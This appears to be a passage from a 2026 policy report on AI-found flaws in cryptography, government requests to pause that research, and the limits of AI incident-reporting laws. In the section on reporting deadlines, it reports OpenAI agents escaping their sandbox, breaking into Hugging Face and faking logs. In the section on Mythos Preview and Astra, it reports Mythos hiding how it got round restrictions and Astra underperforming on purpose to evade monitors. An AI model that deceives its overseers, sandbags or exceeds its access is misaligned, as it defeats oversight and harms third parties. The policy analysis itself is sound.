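| 30 November | The Information reports a pause at OpenAI | Its readers, without the reason |
| 2 December | The NSA and other agencies publish notices, and eight companies support them | The public, without the names of the algorithms |
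| 3 December | The Financial Times and the New York Times report private findings and a request to pause | The public, from unofficial sources |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their joint statement | The public, with the labs' confirmation |
| 6 December | Axios and Reuters describe the earlier contacts and possible new rules | The public, from unofficial sources |

Some outsiders heard before the public. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, also received a briefing. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle as supporters of the 2 December call. They endorsed it the same day, so they presumably had at least some notice.

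### The two notices of 2 December

The NSA addressed its notice to people who run national security systems, which handle classified and military information. Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems* reproduces the notice, which described the labs' discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

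The NSA also signed a milder statement that day with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. They said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography, but still asked industry to upgrade quickly.

Both statements can be true. A weakness may be significant for a military network that must keep secrets for decades, even if no criminal can use it against a bank today. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. Its stronger phrase also covered the dangers of the new discoveries and future quantum computers together, so readers can't tell from it how serious the discoveries are alone.

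The agencies' milder phrase would also be accurate if the threat were immediate but narrow, for example if only a government with enormous computing resources could carry out the attack. So would the labs' later assurance that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Most readers probably took both phrases to mean that nobody can use the weaknesses yet, which may be correct, but neither strictly means that.

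The timing of the notice may have had several causes. VandeHei's column attributes the notice to the labs' private reports and says it came sooner than even the companies expected. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) points out that a rule requiring quantum-resistant algorithms in new national security purchases was due to take effect on 1 January. Officials may also have wanted to speak before the story spread further, since The Information had reported the pause at OpenAI two days earlier and rumours that Anthropic had broken RSA were circulating online.

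### Guesswork after the notices

By an unlucky coincidence, Anthropic had published other cryptography papers on 30 November, about lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Otto linked the government's notice to those papers and reported that Anthropic had become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the standards over the long run. Anyone who accepted that link could have concluded that the NSA was worried about the new algorithms, when it wanted people to adopt them as fast as possible.

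On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic", remained confident in its post-quantum standards and wanted organisations to move to them aggressively. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert and critic of the NSA, observed in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that this seemed to address the published papers but not the private findings. He thought it odd that the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, had been more helpful than NIST, which owns the civilian standards. CAISI, which is part of NIST, had been hearing from the labs since the summer, but the date when NIST's own cryptographers learned of the weaknesses isn't public.

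Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was clearer. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The centre said the discovery concerned other algorithms in current use. The labs did not confirm until 5 December that the lattice papers were unrelated.

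Meanwhile, experts tried to work out the answer from hints. Soghoian collected several of their attempts:

- Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged. He inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
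- Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken".
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices.

None of this confirms the reported weaknesses. Prince's company had a briefing, but he may have been giving cautious general advice. *‘This isn’t over’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had already said in an interview on 1 December, before the notices, that AI was on course to break some of the internet's mathematics. Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call an algorithm broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack would take longer than the age of the universe.

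Valsorda's method shows how hard it is to give useful advice without revealing the problem. The NSA had to tell operators what to remove, and according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), its list included some methods widely used to secure websites. A skilled attacker can read such a list as easily as Valsorda did. By 4 December, the silence about names was probably confusing ordinary users more than capable attackers, though attackers would still have learned from an official confirmation that their effort was worthwhile.

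Markets reacted before the facts were clear. Reuters reported that the 2 December announcement triggered a sharp fall in bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve signatures to show who may spend coins. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, put the losses at more than 20% for bitcoin and 15% for ether, but dated the fall to Friday, two days after the notices. Other news may have contributed. Advance knowledge of the findings would still have been valuable to a trader, which was another reason to limit how many people had it.

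Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Soghoian feared that panic would lead to an upgrade like the one for Y2K but without the years of planning, and that hurried changes would take important systems offline. The notice also led Google and Mozilla, which make web browsers, to speed up their plans within days, as officials had wanted.

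### Accounts of the pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency made the request weeks earlier, before the rumours about RSA. Later accounts differ on who complied.

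| Source | Date | Account of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, as cited by Reuters | 30 November | OpenAI had recently paused potential cryptography breakthroughs |
| The New York Times, as cited by Faisal | 3 December | The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause, with an exception for a small team |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 5 December | No mention of a pause; restricted access to findings and stronger safeguards |
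| Axios, as copied by interstice | 6 December | The administration asked labs to pause; unclear whether all did |
| Reuters, reprinted by Geo News | 6 December | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused at the NSA's request |

Reuters, which gives the most detail, says that Anthropic stopped in October and that Google's work nearly stopped in November. Its sources are two unnamed people, only one of whom gave the October date. Wheatley places the NSA's order in the week of the public notices but also repeats that Anthropic stopped in October, so his later date can't apply to every lab.

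The joint statement doesn't settle the question. The labs wrote that "we test our models' cryptographic capabilities" before release, which sounds as if the work was continuing, but this could describe their normal practice or the small team the New York Times mentioned. They also cited an argument against slowing legitimate research, which may mean they had reservations about the NSA's request.

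Sam Altman came closest to confirming an arrangement. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how people did such work and who saw the results and when. He did not say that OpenAI had paused. The request almost certainly happened and at least some of the labs probably complied, but it is uncertain how completely they stopped.

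### Why Anthropic could publish in July

Four months before the government's warning, Anthropic had published very detailed attacks on cryptography. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two main results, each of which Claude Mythos Preview found for about $100,000 in computing costs.

The first was an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a future NIST standard and had survived two years of expert review. In 60 hours, the model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited, and used it to cut the effective key length roughly in half. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

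The second result was about AES, the cipher that encrypts much of the world's data once two computers have agreed on a key. The version studied here scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. The model made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. But the attack still requires someone to encrypt 2^105 (about 4 × 10^31) messages of the attacker's choice, so nobody could carry it out, and it doesn't affect the full cipher.

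Anthropic followed a process close to ordinary coordinated disclosure. It told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies of the papers to the US government and industry partners. It then released them with the researchers' prompts and some of the model's reasoning, so outside cryptographers could study both the attacks and the ability behind them.

The most important difference between the July and December findings is that nobody depended on the systems attacked in July. HAWK was a proposal, and no product used the seven-round version of AES. Publishing the attacks gave criminals nothing to break, and it stopped NIST from adopting a signature scheme without knowing its real strength. By contrast, publishing an attack on an algorithm that secures websites could put existing users at risk.

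The remedies also differ. HAWK's designers could double the size of its keys or abandon it, and no one outside the project had to do anything. The post-quantum standards already provide a remedy for the December weaknesses, but installing it everywhere takes years. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) describes an order that gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move certain high-value systems to those standards. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, expect to need until the first half of 2027. Some devices have cryptography built into hardware that owners will have to replace.

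Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. That would be too short here, because most users would still be exposed after 90 days. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have a good case for keeping the method secret, perhaps for several years.

The case for delaying the warning is weaker. Replacements were available, so organisations could have started switching sooner if someone had told them that the older algorithms were weaker than they thought. Officials could have given that advice without describing an attack, as they eventually did in December. Meanwhile, companies and individuals continued to send data that an adversary could store and read later.

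Some delay was still reasonable. A model can produce a convincing attack that doesn't work, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result. If officials had announced an unverified break in September, they could have caused the same panic over an attack that didn't work. The June order had also started to speed up the move to new algorithms, so the government was already encouraging the right change without giving its latest reason. But publishing that reason evidently led Google and Mozilla to move faster.

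Anthropic ended its July post by asking how researchers should react if a model found a flaw with an immediate real-world impact, and said that academia, government and industry would need to help answer. In the autumn, government and a few companies seem to have answered the question mostly by themselves. As Soghoian understands it, the academics who knew had to promise secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke.

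### The secret behind the DES cipher

The NSA had previously asked a company to keep a code-breaking discovery secret. In the early 1970s, IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. DES scrambles each block of data in 16 rounds. Each round uses eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, to replace groups of bits with other groups in an irregular way.

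By 1974, IBM's team knew about a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the outputs. In a perfect cipher, the differences between the outputs would look random. If some differences appear too often, the attacker can use them to learn about the secret key. IBM chose the S-boxes to make such patterns as rare as it could.

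The NSA already knew the technique. After discussions with the agency, IBM kept both the attack and the design rules for the S-boxes secret, because an expert could have worked out the attack from the rules. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the two academics who published differential cryptanalysis around 1990, discovered it independently. They found that DES resisted it remarkably well, and that even small changes to the S-boxes could make the cipher much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the original team, confirmed in IBM's research journal that the team knew about the attack when they designed DES. He explained that disclosure would have reduced America's advantage over other countries in cryptography.

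Secrecy gave the NSA about 16 years to use the attack against ciphers whose designers didn't know to guard against it. The public can't judge how much intelligence this produced. People who used DES lost little, because IBM had built a defence into the cipher before it stopped discussing the attack.

The secrecy did harm others. Designers elsewhere kept creating vulnerable ciphers, including FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987 that researchers later broke with this technique. The unexplained S-boxes also made people suspect that the NSA had hidden a trapdoor in DES. The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated and reported in 1978 that the agency had not tampered with the design, but the committee could not publish the design rules, so many cryptographers remained suspicious.

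The critics were wrong about the S-boxes but right to complain from the start that 56-bit DES keys were too short. The NSA had encouraged IBM to shorten the keys. In 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a DES key in under three days by trying one after another. The NSA had helped protect the cipher against a sophisticated attack but left it open to this simple one. Outsiders who couldn't see the reasoning had no good way to tell which of their worries was justified.

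The precedent supports the labs in one respect, because it shows that a company can sometimes keep an attack secret for years without harming its own users. But IBM's users were already protected, whereas in 2026 people were still using the weak algorithms while the labs and the government stayed silent. The secret may also last for a much shorter time, because two labs found weaknesses separately within the same few months, and a third may need far less than 16 years.

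### Whether secrecy can hold

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography, argued in her Fortune essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the field should respond with more research. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she wanted defences that organisations could change more easily, though she did not think the labs' findings showed that current encryption was failing. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

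Her argument is strongest as a case for testing the new algorithms. If researchers stop attacking them, the world could spend years moving to standards with flaws of their own, and a hostile government might find those flaws first. In NIST's earlier competition, for example, the post-quantum candidate SIKE reached a late stage before researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop.

VandeHei's column reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. That fear is reasonable, because a description of a mathematical attack may fit in a short file that a thief needs to copy only once. The labs have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, but OpenAI's failure to contain its own agents in July probably did not ease that fear.

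A pause limits how many dangerous results there are to steal. It protects less against theft of the model itself, since the thief can use it to repeat the research. It also doesn't stop foreign labs from making the same discoveries independently. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the lead. The comparison is crude, because the estimate covers AI in general and American models kept improving during the pause, but it suggests that a long pause could be risky.

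The NSA is considering more permanent rules. According to Reuters, it has shown AI companies proposals that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, limit customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses, and let the agency see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. If the government required clearances, this would be its strictest control on cryptography since the 1990s, when it tried and failed to restrict the use and export of strong encryption.

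Requiring clearances could exclude many of the people best able to judge a result. The labs employ foreign researchers, and one source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if it were classified. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," said Soghoian, who thinks the plan is bound to fail because foreign companies would carry on.

Another difficulty is that the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into other countries'. Soghoian told Reuters that you never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge. He also asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses and had been using them. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which is some evidence that the NSA didn't already know, though an intelligence agency might not share such a secret even with a close ally. The US government has a process for deciding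 whether to disclose software flaws it finds, but Soghoian believes the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on mathematics.

A first look would make the NSA the regular first recipient of such news outside a lab, a role it has already begun to play in its reported reviews of unreleased models. That would at least give researchers a clear place to take an alarming result. But the NSA can't replace the cryptography in everyone's browsers, banks and phones, and the people who can would still depend on the agency to tell them. A first look would be easier to defend if it came with a deadline for informing them.

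## Laws that require labs to report

Three legal regimes set deadlines for labs to report to a government: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice. All three focus on harmful incidents, so a lab that discovers an alarming ability in an unreleased model may have no duty to report it promptly. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has also enacted an incident-reporting law.

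| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents; large developers also summarise risks from internal use | The same | Serious incidents; a Model Report for each model on the market |
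| To whom | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| How fast after an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Whether the public sees the report | No; lawmakers get anonymised yearly figures from 2027 | No; lawmakers get anonymised yearly figures from 2028 | The Code has no duty to publish incident reports |
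| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies as soon as a company begins training a model it intends to take past the computing threshold. An incident report can be very short, giving the date, why the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports.

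Only the state's attorney general can seek a fine, and only from a "large" developer, meaning one with yearly revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine for a violation is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest of these companies. Smaller developers must also report incidents but face no fine under the law if they don't. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a secrecy clause in such a contract might prevent a lab from reporting a finding to California.

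New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of her state's law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law copies most of California's definitions but sets a stricter reporting deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A lab therefore can't delay reporting by putting off its formal conclusion, as it could under Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models. The New York office may also consider further reporting requirements, which might include notices about new capabilities.

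In Europe, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) turns the requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

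Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. Companies can also show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Latham & Watkins's *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* criticizes the Code for leaving the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. The European Commission has tried to make companies less afraid of reporting by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether that will hold in practice.

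The Code also comes closest to requiring labs to report a surprising capability. A company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. It must update the report if, for example, further training or new tools change the model, or if it finds that its risk assessment was materially wrong. If customers discovered a dangerous ability that the lab had missed, the lab might therefore have to tell the AI Office, even if nobody had used the ability to do harm. The company has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, then five business days to submit it.

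### What counts as a critical safety incident

New York's law uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53. The theft or alteration of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a lab's strongest model, the lab would not have to report the theft under this clause until somebody was hurt. SB 53's employee protections use a wider definition that also covers thefts that lead to property damage.

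Developers must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A newly found ability may create such a risk, but the developer has nothing to report under this clause until harm results.

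A loss of control has to cause death or bodily injury to count as a reportable incident. An agent that escapes and destroys another company's data would not meet that condition, although damage above $1 billion could qualify as harm from a catastrophic risk.

A model deceiving its developer is the only kind of incident that requires no harm. It counts only if it happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

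An unexpected capability that involves no harm or deception fits none of the four kinds of incident. Suppose a lab's biologists find that a new model can design a dangerous virus better than any human expert. Nobody has stolen the model or been hurt, and the model has followed its instructions honestly, so the lab doesn't have to send California or New York an incident report. If the model had instead hidden its skill by deliberately failing the biology test, the lab might have to report it, because the test was designed to measure knowledge of biology rather than deception.

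Earlier drafts of SB 53 were broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes lawmakers made to satisfy opponents. They limited some kinds of incident to events that actually cause harm and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. They also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

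### Summaries of risk from internal use

California may still learn about the virus-designing model through a separate reporting duty. If the lab is a large developer and its staff use the model, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. In New York, a developer can use a different schedule only if the state office agrees.

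This duty doesn't depend on harm or deception, but a lab can meet it months after discovering a capability. If a lab files a summary on 1 January and discovers a surprising capability on 10 January, its next summary is due on 1 April, 81 days after the discovery. If the lab hasn't finished assessing the risk by then, it may have nothing to summarise until July. SB 53 doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be or require the lab to include test results.

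The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what a lab must include. Among cyberattacks, it covers only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The cryptographic weaknesses reported in December 2026 may fall outside it, because a spy agency that used one would probably direct the attack itself. A major advance in pure mathematics would also fall outside it.

Few officials will read these summaries, because California's emergency office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. California's law, SB 53, lets officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. New York's law lets officials share incident reports and summaries with other government bodies. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their risk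 assessments for internal models. The legislature justified secrecy on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

### The deadlines for the Hugging Face break-in

Reuters reported that OpenAI staff found evidence of its models' role in the break-in during the weekend that began on 18 July 2026. OpenAI gives the date of discovery as 20 July. The deadlines below assume that OpenAI made the discovery on 18 July and that the event qualified for reporting everywhere. Each deadline would be two days later using OpenAI's date.

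| Regime | Calculation | Report due | Was the law in force? | Did the event qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 18 July + 72 hours | 21 July | No | Probably not, since the definition matches California's |
| European Union | 18 July + 5 days, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 23 July | Yes, but enforcement had not begun | Uncertain |
| California | 18 July + 15 days | 2 August | Yes | No, according to the state |

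OpenAI told the public on 21 July, and none of these reports would have been due before then. Hugging Face had already shut the agents out on 13 July. A reporting duty would have been more useful if it had covered what OpenAI's staff saw in May. A 15-day deadline counted from 26 May would have fallen on 10 June, about a month before the break-in. But in May the agents had only exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission, which caused none of the harm that SB 53 requires before a lab must report.

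Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. The office seems clearly right about the harm-based clauses, because there were no reports of injuries and no evidence of damage close to $1 billion.

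The deception clause is harder to dismiss. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, a detail that became public 16 days after Snow spoke. OpenAI could reply that the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated grader, or that their deception did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That would be a reasonable defence, but the state should have given a fuller public answer.

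In Europe, whether OpenAI had to report the attack depends on which model was responsible. The Next Web says the AI Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never did this with the research model that most of the agents ran on. But some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun offering to approved customers in June. If Sol was on the European market by mid-July, OpenAI may have had to report Sol's part in the attack. The Code covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", so a company can't ignore an incident just because it happened during a test.

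No filing about the break-in under any of these laws is publicly known. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that could mean phone calls or voluntary briefings. Because reports to the state are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a lab has filed one. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The emergency office's first yearly report to lawmakers, due from January 2027, may show whether the office has reviewed any incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has separately announced an investigation into the attack.

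### Mythos Preview and Astra

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic found in early 2026 that Mythos Preview could attack well-protected software, but the ability alone did not qualify as a critical safety incident. Some behavior by early versions came closer to qualifying. During internal use, they occasionally hid what they had done to get round a restriction. This deception happened outside a test, so the law required Anthropic to report it if it showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic rated the overall risk very low but higher than before. No report is publicly known.

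SB 53 requires a lab to publish its deployment report by the time a third party can use the model, unless access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. A few customers had Mythos Preview several weeks before Anthropic published the system card on 7 April. If they were mainly using it to find flaws in their own software, the report was arguably late. Anthropic described the customers as testing the model, so the exception may apply.

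In August, OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached a Critical level, but this was not a reportable incident either, because the model had harmed nobody. Astra evaded OpenAI's monitors by deliberately underperforming, but it did so in tests designed to see whether it could, and the deception clause excludes such tests. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk from its staff using Astra, it had to include that assessment in a confidential summary.

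Astra's release in September did trigger a public duty. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so such a failure could lead to a fine. The accusation is not a finding by the attorney general or a court.

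### Efforts to strengthen the state laws

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects the request with the Hugging Face incident. A company that has just had an embarrassing failure has an obvious reason to support regulation, but it can still be right that the law was too narrow.

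Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. An audit might have uncovered OpenAI's containment problems, but a yearly one could easily have missed a problem that grew from a single note to a break-in within two months.

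On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). Twelve days later he signed further measures, announced in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These steps came too late to change what OpenAI had to report about the July break-in.

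Enforcement is another weakness. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether labs comply, and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. This matters especially for internal models, because no customer can notice when a confidential summary leaves something out.

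### Models that labs use but don't sell

The public and the EU's AI Office can learn about a model from the reports labs must produce at release, but none of the three regimes requires such a report for a model that stays inside the lab. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025) found that governance of internal deployment was largely absent. It suggested extending safety frameworks to internal models and giving selected information to governments. SB 53 adopted part of this proposal five months later. In 2026, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues proposed public summaries of internal deployments, which would go further.

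Changing the definition of an incident would close another part of the gap. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that "did or could have caused harm" as incidents. Under that definition, OpenAI's agents reaching the internet in May could have been an incident. A new capability would still fit awkwardly, because it is not an event. A law might instead treat the first test in which a model shows the capability as the event to report.

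*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends the basic approach of letting labs design their own precautions while officials check the results. It recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also argues that early decisions, such as how officials sort incident reports, are likely to shape the system for years. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

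The usual objections to wider reporting are that it would burden companies, could lead to leaks and would probably produce too many reports. The burden is the weakest objection for the largest labs, which already test their models and write up the results. Reporting would burden small developers more, and the revenue threshold in the state laws is meant to reduce that burden.

Leaks are a more serious concern. An office that held descriptions of the most dangerous abilities of every lab's unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies, and staff at a state emergency office may have less experience than the NSA in protecting such secrets. But the first notice could give only the model, the general kind of ability and a person to call. The lab could keep the technical details until officials had a secure way to receive them.

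A law could limit the number of reports by requiring notice only when a result in a field such as biology or cybersecurity far exceeds the lab's written forecast. Legislators could also extend the European rule on updating Model Reports to models in internal use, so that labs would report material changes in risk but not every odd result.

### Bills before Congress

Congress could solve some of these problems nationwide, but the relevant bills are still pending. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

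- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would do this without setting binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a lab to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

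Evaluators inside the labs would make the biggest difference to who hears first, because they could learn of a surprising result soon after the lab's own testers, without waiting for an incident or a planned release. Approval before release would force a lab to show officials any model it wanted to sell, but they might not see one like Anthropic's Model 2. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in early 2027, they would probably begin in the second half of 2028.

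A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. A lab that discovered a forbidden trait could already have broken the law, which might discourage its staff from looking for one.

The state laws already allow for a federal reporting system. If Congress or a federal agency created incident-reporting rules at least as strict as California's, California could accept compliance with them in place of reports to the state. New York could do the same, but labs would still have to send the state a copy of each report when they sent the original to the federal government.

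## Protection for employees who report

Unless a government tests a model itself, it learns about a surprising capability only if the lab's managers report it or an employee bypasses them. Employees who do that risk their jobs, their shares in the company and their chances of working at another lab. Since 2024 some labs have published policies meant to make such reports safer, and legislators have passed or proposed laws. But most of these policies and laws protect employees who report that a rule has been broken, and a lab usually hasn't broken one when its model becomes unexpectedly good at something dangerous.

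### OpenAI's disputes with its staff in 2024

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), according to a Vox report summarised in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned in February 2024, told a Senate hearing that people who signed were also forbidden to reveal the agreement (San Francisco Public Press). Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

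In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that existing whistleblower laws mainly help people who report lawbreaking, and that no rules yet covered many of the dangers they had in mind, as Tom's Guide reported. AI News lists their four requests to the labs:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, and don't retaliate against people who raise concerns about risk;
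- give staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts;
- let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- don't retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

A company would find the last request hardest to accept, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed. Jacob Hilton, who signed the letter, credited OpenAI for changing its exit agreements but said employees might still fear dismissal or a lawsuit.

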